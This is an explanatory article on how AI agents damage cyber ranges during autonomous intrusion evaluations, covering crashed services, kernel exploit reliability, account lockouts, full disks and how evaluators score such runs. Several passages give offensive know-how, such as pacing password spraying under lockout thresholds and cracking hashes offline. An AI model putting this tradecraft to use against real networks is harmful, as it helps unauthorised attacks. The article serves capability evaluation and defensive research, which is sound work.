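# Damage to the test network during AI intrusion evaluations: fragile targets, restarts and scoring

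## How an AI intrusion test runs and how the network changes during it

An AI intrusion test measures how far an AI system can get in breaking into a computer network without human help. Governments and AI developers run these tests on new models because a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself would enable attacks by people who now lack the skill or time. Evaluators can't attack a network that someone is using, so they build one that is isolated from real systems, called a cyber range or just a range. They then tell an agent to attack it. The agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text.

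The machines in a range run ordinary operating systems and server software, and can break. An agent may crash a service while trying to exploit it, or lock an account by guessing at its password. If a later stage of the attack needs that service or account, the attempt fails. It is hard to tell how much of such a failure reflects the agent's ability and how much the network's fragility, and the answer depends a good deal on how the test works.

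### From single puzzles to networks

Ranges grew out of a simpler test, the capture-the-flag challenge. Its designer hides a secret string, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and whoever returns it solves the challenge. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that this format appeals to evaluators because a program can grade an attempt by comparing two strings. The paper describes work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023.

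Most of these puzzles are small. *CyberExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual benchmark as one where the agent faces one vulnerable service and retrieves one flag, after which the environment shuts down. A crash spoils only one attempt at one task, because nothing else in the test depends on the service. *CyberExplorer*'s own benchmark is larger, with 40 vulnerable web services on one virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software), but the services do not communicate with one another or keep any lasting state. An agent that crashes one can still attack the other 39, unless it exhausts the machine they all share.

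For a range, by contrast, AISI's engineers run many virtual machines on powerful physical servers, Ghanem said, which lets them mix operating systems and put firewalls between parts of the network. An agent has to find something in one part and use it in another, and sometimes go back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines its ranges as expert-built networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities in "sequential attack chains". Each scored stage of a chain is a step, and most steps need something from an earlier one, such as a password or access to a machine that can reach the next machine.

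Steps also depend on services that the whole network shares. In a typical Windows company network, one machine or a small group of machines checks all staff passwords. If that login service stops, every step that requires a fresh login fails, including steps on machines that still work. One failure can therefore block several steps at once, which rarely happens in a single-machine puzzle.

### What happens in a run

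A run is one attempt by one agent on one fresh copy of the range. The agent works through a command line, the text interface that administrators also use to control servers. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it on the attacking machine and returns the output as text, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. Rani and colleagues give their agents four tools, for running a command, submitting a flag, creating a file and giving up. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agent in Zero Energy, a newer and harder AISI range, starts on a virtual machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. The agent has network access and an objective, but no login for the company's systems.

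The agent learns about the range only through text. A service it has just crashed may look the same as a service behind a firewall or a wrong address, because the connection times out in each case. The evaluator's feedback does little to clear this up. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on AISI's cyber tasks, the models learned whether they had completed the task but received no signal of partial progress. An agent can therefore go on working for a long time without finding out that it has destroyed something it needs.

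The run eventually stops when it uses up its budget, a fixed limit on time, steps, money or tokens. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that models read and write. AISI allows 100 million tokens for a run on its best-known range, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. At the prices AISI gave in July 2026, such a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download.

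These budgets are large because McFadyen and colleagues found that tight limits understate what recent models can do. A failure may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. But a longer run also means more actions against the same machines, and so presumably more chances to break one. McFadyen and colleagues class AISI's range as "stateful", meaning that changes to the environment persist from one action to the next. A failed exploit, unlike a wrong answer to a mathematics question, can therefore change the system that the agent is working on.

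### How evaluators count success

The oldest measure is whether the agent can recover a secret string. Zero Energy uses a variant in which the agent must recover the stored hash of one administrator's password, which it could hardly obtain without controlling the system that holds it. Evaluators can also ask the agent to prove control of a host by leaving a marker there, such as a small file with an agreed name. Ghanem wanted ranges to also test for real effects, such as whether data left the network or whether an industrial controller responded to the attacker.

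Damage affects these measures differently. A string that the agent has already submitted still counts if the server crashes later. If a marker is lost with the disk that held it, a checker that looks for it only at the end of the run won't find it.

An evaluator can score a long attack chain by counting the steps the agent completes, or by counting only the runs in which it finishes the whole chain. Step counts give credit for partial progress, so they can distinguish between two models that never finish. Completion is stricter and closer to what a defender would worry about. If a service the agent needs becomes unavailable near the end of the chain, the agent scores well on steps but zero on completion.

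### "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 hosts on four subnets (separately addressed parts of a network). The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts without credentials. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it must find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally reach a protected database.

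AISI points out that the range has no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms on a defended network. An agent therefore has little reason to avoid damaging a target, except that the target's failure may hinder it later in the same run.

The first model to finish was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed the chain in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps over all ten, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The latest completion figures in AISI's own posts come from May 2026, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

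| Model | Runs that finished "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and this one is later than the one AISI had tested in April. The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

Three of the ten April runs reached all 32 steps, so given the overall average, the other seven must have averaged about 18. Step counts don't show why those seven stopped. AISI makes a similar point about the open-weight models it tested in July, noting that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan. A run would look the same on the chart if a server needed for the next step had crashed. Neither the April post nor the May post counts damaged runs, meaning runs in which the agent removed something a later step needed, so readers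 can't tell from them how many of the failures, if any, happened this way.

Ten runs is also a small sample. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of ranges, reports high variance from run to run, so a single attempt means little. With 3 completions in 10, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate is about 7% to 65%. Losing one run to a broken server can move the measured rate by ten percentage points.

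A risk of damage that looks negligible at each step can matter over a long chain. If each of 32 steps carried an independent 1% chance that the agent destroys something it needs and cannot get back, about 72% of runs (0.99^32) would escape such damage. The rest, more than a quarter, would fail however skilled the agent was. This calculation is only a rough illustration, since steps differ a great deal in how much they strain a target.

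AISI has since built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not deliberately include a route through it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that went to completion. An infrastructure problem unrelated to the attack cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out of the count is easy to defend, but it is much less obvious how the scoring rules should treat a run that the agent itself cut short by breaking the network.

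### A six-step example

"The Last Ones" is too large to follow machine by machine, but a smaller, invented range with the same structure makes the dependencies visible. The goal is the domain controller, the machine that manages all logins. Only one route leads there, and only one staff account matters.

| Step | What the step needs | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the hosts | A connection to the network | The addresses of the machines |
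| 2. Enter the web server | A running web server | A position inside the network |
| 3. Obtain a staff password | Files on the web server | The password of one staff account |
| 4. Log in to the file server | The staff account, the file server, and the domain controller to check the password | A machine from which it can reach the database server |
| 5. Exploit the database server | The access from step 4 and a running database server | An administrator's password |
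| 6. Reach the domain controller | The administrator's password and a running domain controller | Control of all logins |

The database server is fragile, so a failed attempt to exploit it may crash it. If it crashes during step 5 and nothing brings it back, step 5 fails, and so does step 6, because the administrator's password was on that server. The agent then scores four out of six, whether it was one attempt away from success or would never have found the right approach.

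Losing the staff account does more harm. Suppose the agent has the password but, before logging in to the file server, triggers a lockout, a rule that disables an account after too many wrong guesses. Steps 4, 5 and 6 then fail, and the agent ends with a score of three. The file server, database server and domain controller are all still running, so an evaluator who checked only whether the machines were up would see nothing wrong.

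The domain controller is the last target, but it also checks the login in step 4, long before the agent has the means to attack it. An agent that overloads it early, perhaps with careless scanning, can't complete step 4 or any step after it.

The timing of damage affects a run as much as the kind of damage. If a database server crashes after the agent has copied the administrator's password, the crash doesn't set the agent back, and the run can still reach six. If the staff account locks after step 4, the outcome depends on whether the agent's existing session on the file server stays open.

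### What a snapshot restores

Evaluators want every run to begin with the network in the same state, and virtual machines make this practical. A virtual machine's disk and memory exist as data on a physical server, so an evaluator can save a copy of the machine's state, called a snapshot, and return the machine to it later. Restoring the whole range between runs undoes the previous agent's effects, including crashed services, locked accounts and deleted files. Without this or an equivalent rebuild from scratch, later runs would start with damage from earlier ones, and evaluators could not treat the runs as separate attempts.

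Resetting the network between runs does not repair damage during a run. In the six-step range, a database server that fails in step 5 stays down until the evaluator resets the network for the next attempt, unless the server recovers by itself or the agent gets it working again. Restoring that one server to its snapshot mid-run would require a person or program to detect the failure and start the reset, which would also erase any foothold the agent had gained on the server.

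Help Net Security reports that the median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a service failed permanently in the third hour of a 42.6-hour run, it would be unavailable for the remaining 40 hours or so.

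## Why services crash under attack

A service may stop during a run because of the agent, or because of an unrelated problem such as a software fault or a lack of memory. An evaluator can estimate the background failure rate by running a fresh copy of the range without an agent for the length of a run and counting the failures. Target fragility refers only to how likely a target is to fail under an attacker's actions, including scans and failed attacks.

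Whether a server crashes depends on the attack as much as on the server, so the same server may survive one exploit (an input or program that takes advantage of a flaw) and crash under another. Metasploit is a large public collection of exploits and other testing programs. Rapid7 (2012), the company behind it, warned that using an exploit on the wrong system can destabilise that system, so its reviewers checked whether an exploit first identifies the software it is about to attack.

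Whether a service crashes also depends heavily on the kind of flaw being exploited. Rapid7's *The Modules Page* reserves its top rank for exploits that never crash the service, and gives SQL injection and command execution as examples. In SQL injection, the attacker types database instructions into an input such as a search box, and the database runs them like any other query. The software should have rejected the input, but processing it doesn't corrupt the software's memory. *AgentCyberRange* includes both SQL injection and command execution in its web tasks, so an agent can presumably fail at these many times without bringing the server down. In the six-step range, a flaw of this kind would make the web server a sturdy target, while the database server is fragile if the only way in is to corrupt its memory.

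### Wrong guesses about memory

A running program's memory holds data and the addresses the processor follows to find the next instruction or piece of data. A memory flaw lets an attacker overwrite some of this memory. To gain control, the attacker usually has to replace a particular address with one that leads somewhere useful, which requires knowing or guessing the memory layout. Modern operating systems make this harder by randomizing the layout, which also varies with the program's version and what the program has done since it started.

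If the guess is wrong, the program follows an invalid address or treats ordinary data as an address. The processor signals a fault and the operating system ends the program. Sometimes the program keeps running and fails only when it uses the damaged memory, which makes the crash harder to trace to the action that caused it.

When an ordinary program crashes, the other programs on the machine keep running. A crash in the kernel, the core of the operating system, is worse because every program relies on the kernel for memory and access to hardware. A kernel that kept running with corrupted memory might destroy files, so it stops the whole machine when it detects a fault it can't recover from. This is called a kernel panic on Linux and a blue screen on Windows. Every service on the machine goes down, along with any program the agent was running there.

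*Playing for K(H)eaps* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains why guesses about kernel memory often go wrong. The Linux kernel hands out memory in small slots, and the exploit needs its data to land in one particular slot. Meanwhile, other programs keep taking and releasing slots. For one common slot size, the researchers counted about one of these operations per second per processor on an idle machine and almost 58,000 on a busy one. The kernel may also move the exploit partway through to a different processor, which has its own list of free slots. The exploit can therefore miss its slot and crash the machine even when the attacker fully understands the flaw.

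### Devices that stop under a scan

An agent can also bring a device down before it tries to exploit anything. It usually starts by scanning the network, which means sending messages to many addresses and noting which ones reply. This barely affects a modern server, but a small industrial controller may have little memory and room for only a few connections, which a fast scan can use up. Its network software may also mishandle messages that its makers never expected, so a single odd message can make the device malfunction.

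Even a ping sweep, which only checks whether a machine is at each address, can disrupt an industrial network. During one sweep of a live network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, an arm on standby swung round 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of its reach. In another incident, a sweep meant only to list the machines in a chip factory made a control system hang, and the factory lost $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

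Both incidents are more than twenty years old and involved real equipment, so they are weak evidence of how often a scan would disrupt a range of ordinary virtual servers. They are more relevant to ranges that include real or closely simulated industrial controllers. If a device on such a range fails during the first scan, that shows only that the agent scanned carelessly.

### Metasploit's labels as a scale of fragility

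Evaluators can use Metasploit's existing vocabulary for this. Each attack program in Metasploit is called a module, and the documentation requires anyone who writes a new module to record its stability, reliability and side effects. The stability labels come closest to a scale of fragility. The last column below applies them to the database server in step 5 of the six-step range, assuming the evaluator doesn't intervene.

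| Stability label | Meaning | If it happens to the database server |
|---|---|---|
| CRASH_SAFE | Should not crash the service or the operating system | The agent can try again at once |
| CRASH_SERVICE_RESTARTS | May crash the service, which then restarts | The agent can try again after a wait |
| CRASH_SERVICE_DOWN | May crash the service, which may stay down | Steps 5 and 6 fail unless the agent revives the service |
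| CRASH_OS_RESTARTS | May crash the operating system, which then restarts | The agent can try again, but everything running on the machine has stopped |
| CRASH_OS_DOWN | May crash the operating system, which may stay down | Steps 5 and 6 fail, and so does anything else that needs the machine |
| SERVICE_RESOURCE_LOSS | Makes a resource unavailable to the service | Depends on whether step 5 needs the resource |
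| OS_RESOURCE_LOSS | Makes a resource unavailable to the operating system | Depends on whether step 5 needs the resource |

The first five labels run roughly from harmless to severe, although a crashed machine that restarts may do less harm than a crashed service that doesn't. The two labels for lost resources don't fit into that order.

The reliability labels describe how reliably a module gets a session, which is a working connection through which the attacker controls the target. A module may fail on its first attempt (FIRST_ATTEMPT_FAIL), get a session every time (REPEATABLE_SESSION), get one only unreliably, perhaps just once (UNRELIABLE_SESSION), or have to wait for an outside event such as a restart (EVENT_DEPENDENT). These labels matter most in combination with the first set. If a module often fails on its first attempt but is crash-safe, the agent can try again, whereas it may get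 only one try if the failure takes the service down for good.

The side effects include account lockouts, changed configuration files, files left on the disk and traces in the logs. Other labels cover effects that a person nearby might see on a screen, hear or notice in the hardware. Account lockouts are classed as a side effect and not under stability, so a module labelled CRASH_SAFE can still disable an account that the agent needs.

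An evaluator could label each intended step of a range this way while building it, and so know before any agent runs which steps allow only one attempt. But "may crash" covers both a module that crashes one target in two and one that crashes one in a thousand. A module also keeps the same label whatever machine it is used against. An exploit that the agent writes itself has no label, although the kind of flaw it uses still gives some indication of the risk of a crash.

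### How often kernel exploits crash the machine

The best experiments on how often exploits crash their targets concern the Linux kernel. Zeng and colleagues collected public exploits for 17 kernel flaws and, to get a baseline, removed any techniques that made them more reliable. They ran each exploit 5,000 times on a virtual machine, first idle and then under heavy load from a web-server benchmark. A run counted as finished when the exploit either succeeded or caused a kernel panic, so the failures in their figures are crashes.

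On idle machines, the 17 exploits had success rates from 0.04% to 99.34%. Nine crashed the machine more often than they took it over, while seven succeeded about 90% of the time or more. Under load, the range was 0% to 93.70%, and the median fell from about 34% to about 6%. One exploit dropped from 96% to 0.28%, even though the flaw and the attack were the same. A few exploits did better under load.

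A range without simulated staff or customers resembles an idle machine, so kernel exploits will mostly look more reliable there than in a working company, and agents will cause fewer crashes. *Take a Step Further* (2024) reports that its newer technique often succeeds nearly 100% of the time, but it also predicts lower rates on heavily stressed machines.

The attacker's skill also affects these numbers. Zeng and colleagues tested five techniques that exploit writers use to make memory more predictable. One raised an exploit's success rate on an idle machine from 1.48% to 99.94%. Another lowered a different exploit's success rate from 97.64% to 0.10%. Seven of the 11 experienced kernel exploit writers they interviewed believed this technique helped against all the types of flaw in the study, but it consistently helped against only one. Crashes therefore result partly from bad luck and partly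 from poor choices of technique, which even experts make.

AI agents can now write fairly reliable kernel exploits. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tested 17 agent-written exploits for the Android kernel, running each ten times on freshly started virtual phones. The median success rate was 90%. Seven exploits worked every time, and only two were very fragile, succeeding 30% and 10% of the time. Spending a further $7.76 on model use raised one exploit's success rate from 40% to 100%, while spending about $305 on another left it at 30%.

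These agents practised on their own virtual phone, where a crash wasted only time and money. The 90% therefore applies to finished exploits, and attempts made during development presumably crash the target far more often. An agent in a range makes even its first attempt on the only copy of the target, unless it can build a replica on its own machine.

Shehada and Qian trace an exploit's reliability mainly to whether it has to win a race against other activity on the machine and whether it can safely try again after losing one. Being able to retry safely can make a large difference. Suppose that each attempt independently succeeds with probability *s*, crashes the machine with probability *c*, and otherwise fails harmlessly. If the agent has plenty of time, its chance of succeeding before it causes a crash is *s* / (*s* + *c*). An exploit that works 10% of the time and crashes the machine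 2% of the time will therefore get into about 83% of machines, compared with 10% if every failed attempt caused a crash.

### The BlueKeep crashes

Attacks on real networks show the same pattern, though with less exact numbers. BlueKeep is a flaw in the remote-desktop service of Windows 7 and some older versions of Windows Server. Microsoft (2019) recorded a rise in crashes of that service from 10 to 100 a day on certain sets of vulnerable machines, starting on 6 September 2019, the day a Metasploit module for the flaw came out. If the original ten a day continued, the module accounts for about nine in ten of the later crashes. Microsoft calls the connection likely, and the timing strongly supports it. Evaluators need a background rate because a service may crash without an attack, as this one did before the module existed.

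In late October the module reached the honeypots of Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher. Honeypots are machines exposed on purpose to record attacks. According to *BlueKeep exploit found in the wild* (Bushell-Embling, 2019), all of them except one in Australia began to crash and reboot, more and more often. When the exploit broke into a machine instead of causing a blue screen, Microsoft observed the attackers installing a program that mines cryptocurrency.

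None of these reports includes counts of both break-ins and crashes, so they don't give a crash rate per attempt. They show that criminals will use an unstable exploit. Someone who scans the internet for victims loses little when one machine crashes, because there are many others.

Trend Micro's *BlueKeep Exploit Will Get an Update Following Recent Attacks* reports that the crashes also helped Beaumont discover the attackers' campaign. The title indicates that the exploit module was due for an update, which could make the same Windows machines less likely to crash even if nobody changed them.

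Even a specialist may struggle to explain a crash afterwards. Beaumont shared the Windows crash dump from one of the honeypots, but Kryptos Logic's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) reports that the root cause was difficult to establish because the machines saved only the smaller type of dump. Evaluators can avoid this problem if they set the machines in a range to save full dumps before the first run starts.

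### What a crash shows about the agent's ability

An agent that crashes a service through its intended flaw has found the flaw and reached it with an input that had an effect, but it couldn't control what happened next. This is more progress than never finding the flaw and less than breaking in. How close it is to either depends on how often agents that get this far also manage to break in.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measured this on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They divide exploitation into 16 separately tested achievements on five levels. From lowest to highest, the levels require the agent to reach the flawed code, trigger the flaw, gain limited control inside V8, extend that control past V8's protective sandbox, and redirect the program and run its own code. The agents received a description of each flaw and the patch that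 fixed it, and had three attempts of up to 300 turns each. For four of the nine models, the table gives the number of flaws on which the model reached a given point in at least one attempt.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Limited control inside V8 | Control beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
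| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview ran its own code on about half of the flaws it could trigger. Opus 4.7 triggered 24 flaws but never ran its own code. GPT-5.5 did so once, using OpenAI's own command-line program instead of the benchmark's standard one. For most of these models, a crash was almost never a sign that the agent was about to get in. However, V8 is an unusually well-defended target, and the results date from May 2026. Going from triggering a flaw to controlling it may be much easier on an old database server, or for a newer model.

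An agent can trigger a flaw without crashing the program. Lee and Brumley also count a flaw as triggered if a memory checker reports an error, or if the flawed and repaired versions of V8 end differently. Some flaws rarely cause a crash, because they make V8 produce wrong code without corrupting its memory. An agent can be making progress on one of these while the service looks healthy.

Their test for a crash is stricter, and evaluators could adapt it for ranges. The agent's input must crash the flawed version with a memory fault, while the repaired version exits normally. A crash with any other cause scores nothing. To adapt this, an evaluator could replay the agent's last inputs against two fresh copies of the target, one with the intended flaw and one without. If only the flawed copy fails, the agent had probably reached the flaw. If both fail, it more likely overloaded the service or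 hit an unrelated bug. A single replay wouldn't be conclusive, because the same exploit can succeed once and crash the machine the next time.

Crashes hinder the agent very little in *ExploitBench*, because each submission runs in a fresh copy of the program and the agent keeps credit for what it has already achieved. An agent can crash V8 dozens of times before gaining control of it. In a range without restarts, the first of those crashes might end the attack, so a model's results on a benchmark that provides fresh copies may overstate how far it would get against a single live target.

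An exploit that gains control of a target can also damage it. In one of Shehada and Qian's experiments, an agent's exploit gained full control of the virtual phone but corrupted the kernel. Later requests to the system stalled, and the agent ran out of budget before it could retrieve the secret file that would have proved its success.

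## Locked accounts, full disks and corrupted hosts

An agent can block its own attack while every service in the range is still running. It may lock an account it needs, fill a disk, change a setting, delete a file or lose the connection it was using. Some of this damage clears on its own within the hour, and some lasts until the evaluator restores the network.

### How lockout rules work

On Windows, an administrator sets three values in a lockout rule. The threshold is the number of wrong passwords that locks the account. The counting window is how long the account must go without another wrong password before the count returns to zero. A correct login also resets the count. The duration is how long the lock lasts, and a duration of zero keeps the account locked until an administrator unlocks it.

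A Windows company network counts wrong passwords per account, across all machines, so three wrong guesses at the web server and two at the file server add up to five.

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) reports a Windows test network with a lockout threshold of five wrong passwords and a window and lockout duration of 30 minutes each. Under these rules, an agent can safely make four wrong guesses at an account, wait 30 minutes and make four more, which allows 16 guesses in a two-hour run. Attackers can make more guesses in total by password spraying, which means trying one password on every account before moving on to the next. The network's main domain had 23 users, so spraying 16 passwords makes 368 guesses. But if the agent loses count and tries a fifth wrong password too soon, it may lock all 23 accounts at almost the same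 moment.

An agent that has stolen a password hash can avoid account lockouts by testing guesses against the hash on its own machine, because those guesses never reach the network. It can test them as fast as the hardware allows.

### What a lockout costs

In the six-step range, the agent needs one staff account to log in to the file server in step 4. Suppose the run lasts two hours and the account locks for 30 minutes just before that login. The agent loses a quarter of the run because the range has no other route. If steps 4 to 6 take 40 minutes, the agent can still finish after a lockout that begins in the first 50 minutes (50 + 30 + 40 = 120), but not after a later one.

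If only an administrator can lift the lockout, it lasts until the run ends. The agent can't lift it, because it gets an administrator's password only in step 5, which depends on the login in step 4. If the lockout happens in minute 20, the agent therefore loses the remaining 100 of the run's 120 minutes.

The effect of a lockout also depends on how the evaluator limits the run. Waiting uses hardly any tokens, so an agent that waits out a 30-minute lockout uses very little of AISI's 100-million-token limit. Half an hour is about 1% of a 42.6-hour run, the median length for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

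A locked account rejects even the correct password, so an agent that doesn't recognize the lockout may conclude that the password is wrong and discard it. The account unlocks half an hour later, but by then the agent may have given up on it.

Many lockouts don't hinder the attack because no later step needs the locked account, even if the lockout would cause the account's owner a lot of trouble in a real company.

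### An early experiment with o1 and GPT-4o

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes how an agent dealt with lockouts on *A Game of Active Directory* (GOAD), a realistic, deliberately vulnerable Windows network on which human security testers also practise. Three of its five servers are domain controllers, each with its own domain, and the other two run services such as websites and databases. Scripts imitate staff activity every few minutes. The agent worked from a Kali Linux machine on the same network, with a list of possible usernames but no passwords.

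The agent split the work between two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o. The o1 model kept a written plan and chose the next task. GPT-4o turned the task into commands, had up to ten rounds to complete it, and reported back. GPT-4o carried nothing over from one task to the next, so the agent had a record of a locked account only if o1 wrote it into the plan.

Happe and Cito limited each run to two hours and stopped after six runs because the last two had compromised no new accounts and produced no new leads. They counted an account as compromised only if the agent obtained its password or successfully used a stolen hash or login ticket. The runs compromised 3, 2, 3, 1, 1 and 1 accounts, for a total of five different accounts.

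On average, 35.9% of the agent's commands were invalid. It named options that don't exist, left out required ones or supplied values that made no sense. It still made progress because it often read the error message and corrected the command. The run with the highest share of invalid commands (45.7%) compromised two accounts, while the run with the lowest (27.5%) compromised one.

Most invalid commands probably do no damage, since they fail before they reach a target. Lockouts more likely come from login attempts that run correctly but return a misleading message. Many of the tools report a rejected password as a connection error, so an agent may blame the network and try again, adding to the count of failed logins each time. Happe and Cito warned the agent about this in its prompt and told it to assume that the network was working. That advice is sound on an undamaged network, but if the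 agent had already brought down a domain controller, it would lead the agent to blame its passwords for a real connection failure.

The agent took some care over lockouts. In one run it split its list of usernames into smaller lists and tried passwords on them between other tasks. When it noticed a locked account, it often noted in its plan to try again later. This was sensible because a timed lockout wastes little time if the agent has other tasks.

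However, the prompt included an explicit instruction to avoid lockouts. The agent could also guess passwords for live accounts only from a list it made up itself, and could use a much larger list of common passwords only to crack hashes offline. The experiment therefore shows that the agent could follow an instruction to be careful, but not that it would have been careful without one. Happe and Cito don't count the lockouts, but the agent's notes about trying accounts again later suggest there were some.

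This early result comes from models that OpenAI released in 2024. In the Netidee post *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), Happe says that a newer version of the agent, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reliably takes over one or two of GOAD's three domains for less than two euros. The post doesn't discuss lockouts. A more capable model might make fewer careless guesses, but it might also find more accounts to guess at.

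Other researchers have restricted password guessing in different ways. The planning prompt in *AEGIS* (2026), a system that generates attack paths for cyber defence exercises, excludes it. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) allows it, but counts an attack on passwords as successful only if the model finds a valid password "within a reasonable number of attempts". A ban should prevent most lockouts, but it leaves a common method of attack untested. A limit on attempts keeps the method in the test and penalizes careless guessing even if no account locks.

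### NeuroSploit on the same network

NeuroSploit is a program that gives a language model specialized instructions for each type of attack and checks the model's actions before they reach the network. In October 2026, dos Santos published a test of it on GOAD with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Dos Santos built the tool and wrote the paper alone, so all the results are self-reported.

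The agents began with the password of one ordinary user. An agent with a login can usually look up the lockout rules before it starts guessing passwords, and NeuroSploit requires it to do so. The tool then limits the agent to one guess per account in each round and slows it down to stay below the lockout threshold.

With NeuroSploit, the models took 118 to 182 minutes to compromise all three domains. For comparison, dos Santos gave three Claude Opus models the same login and attack tools but no safeguards. Opus 4.8 took 134 minutes with NeuroSploit and more than 400 without it.

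The paper reports the following about lockouts with Opus 4.8:

| Condition | What the paper reports |
|---|---|
| With NeuroSploit | The safeguard slowed password guessing three times and never had to block it |
| Without NeuroSploit | The model made four spraying attempts that exceeded the lockout threshold |

The tool's safeguard slowed the guessing three times, but nobody can tell from that count what the model would have done at its own pace. The slowdowns therefore can't be treated as three prevented lockouts.

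The four attempts without safeguards are more informative, although the paper doesn't say how many accounts they involved or whether they all happened in one run. It says they would have locked accounts "in production", meaning on a real company network. This wording is puzzling because dos Santos reports a lockout threshold of five on the test network, so attempts above it should have locked accounts there too. The paper doesn't say whether they did. It adds that all three unassisted models issued at least one command that would have caused a lockout in production.

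The paper also calls for caution because it gives the number of unassisted runs as nine in one place and 27 in another. Its configuration assigns the name Winterfell to the network address that Happe and Cito's logs list as Kingslanding. This could be a labelling mistake, but it leaves more doubt about whether the two studies tested the same set-up.

Even if the counts are right, they don't show that newer models are less careful than o1 and GPT-4o, because the prompts differed. Happe and Cito's prompt told the agent to avoid lockouts, while the instruction that dos Santos quotes for the unassisted models asked for a comprehensive test of all domains and didn't mention them. An evaluator could measure the effect of the instruction to avoid lockouts by running the same model on the same network with and without it.

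### Full disks, memory and connections

A lockout rule works as its administrator intended, but the other kinds of damage in this section are mostly accidental, and few have a fixed duration. The table gives one example of each on the six-step range, assuming the evaluator doesn't intervene.

| Damage | How long it lasts | Steps it can block |
|---|---|---|
| The database server's disk fills up | Until someone frees space | 5 and 6 |
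| The web server runs out of memory | Until the demand falls, or until someone restarts a program that the system ended | 2 and 3, and later steps that need the files there |
| The domain controller has no free connections | Until old connections close or time out | 4, and later steps that need a fresh login |
| A changed firewall rule cuts off the file server from the database server | Until someone changes it back | 5 and 6 |
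| The file with the staff password disappears before the agent reads it | Until the evaluator restores it | 3 to 6 |
| The agent loses its session on the file server | Until the agent gets back in | 5 and 6 |

Disks fill up because agents copy tools to the machines they enter and save recordings of network traffic, while the targets log failed logins and strange requests. A database that can't write to its disk may reject changes or stop completely, even though the machine still responds to a ping. Crash dumps also take up space. A full dump is about as large as the machine's memory, so evaluators who save full dumps to diagnose crashes need to leave room for them.

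When Linux runs out of memory, it kills a program to free some, and it tends to choose one that uses a lot. That may well be the database rather than the scan or script the agent started, so an agent can stop a service without ever contacting it. Stopping the script frees memory but doesn't restart the database.

A server that runs out of connections usually recovers by itself. It accepts a limited number at once, and an agent that runs several tools in parallel can use them all. Other programs then can't connect until the agent's tools finish or the server drops the idle connections. If the agent responds to the errors by starting more tools, it may keep the server full for the rest of the run.

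In a replication report, also called *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2026) write that the agent's own Kali machine used about 80 GB of disk space after multiple runs. Agents in the original experiment had installed missing software by themselves, and one in a preliminary test had installed a large vulnerability scanner and its database. Happe and Cito list the 80 GB as a storage requirement and don't mention any run that failed for lack of space.

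The figure suggests that files on the Kali machine carried over from one run to the next. If so, an agent could find an earlier agent's results. This is realistic, because Happe and Cito saw their agent search the disk for a password hash that its planner had failed to pass on. Evaluators should therefore reset the attacking machine as well as the targets.

Judging by the report's figures, a whole range could also run out of disk space at once. GOAD's five virtual disks can hold 300 GB in total, but they take up physical space only as they fill, and during the tests they used 103 GB. Happe and Cito give a minimum of roughly 190 GB for the physical computer, which is barely more than the targets, the Kali machine and the agent software used together. Their own computer had 1 TB. On a computer with the minimum, an agent whose actions added another 10 GB of data could fill the physical disk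 while every virtual machine still showed plenty of free space. Machines that the agent had never touched might then stall at their next write to disk.

### Losing the way in

An agent can also hinder its own attack by losing access it has gained. A restart ends any session on that machine, and so does a crash of the program the agent exploited to get in. The agent may also end the session itself, for example by stopping a process it doesn't recognize or changing the network settings of the machine it is working through.

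How much this sets the agent back depends on how it got in. An agent that logged in with a password can usually log in again within seconds, but one that used an exploit that works only once may have no way back, even though the machine is working. In the six-step range, an agent that loses its position on the web server after step 3 still has the staff password. If it can reach the file server only through the web server, though, it has to repeat step 2 before it can use the password.

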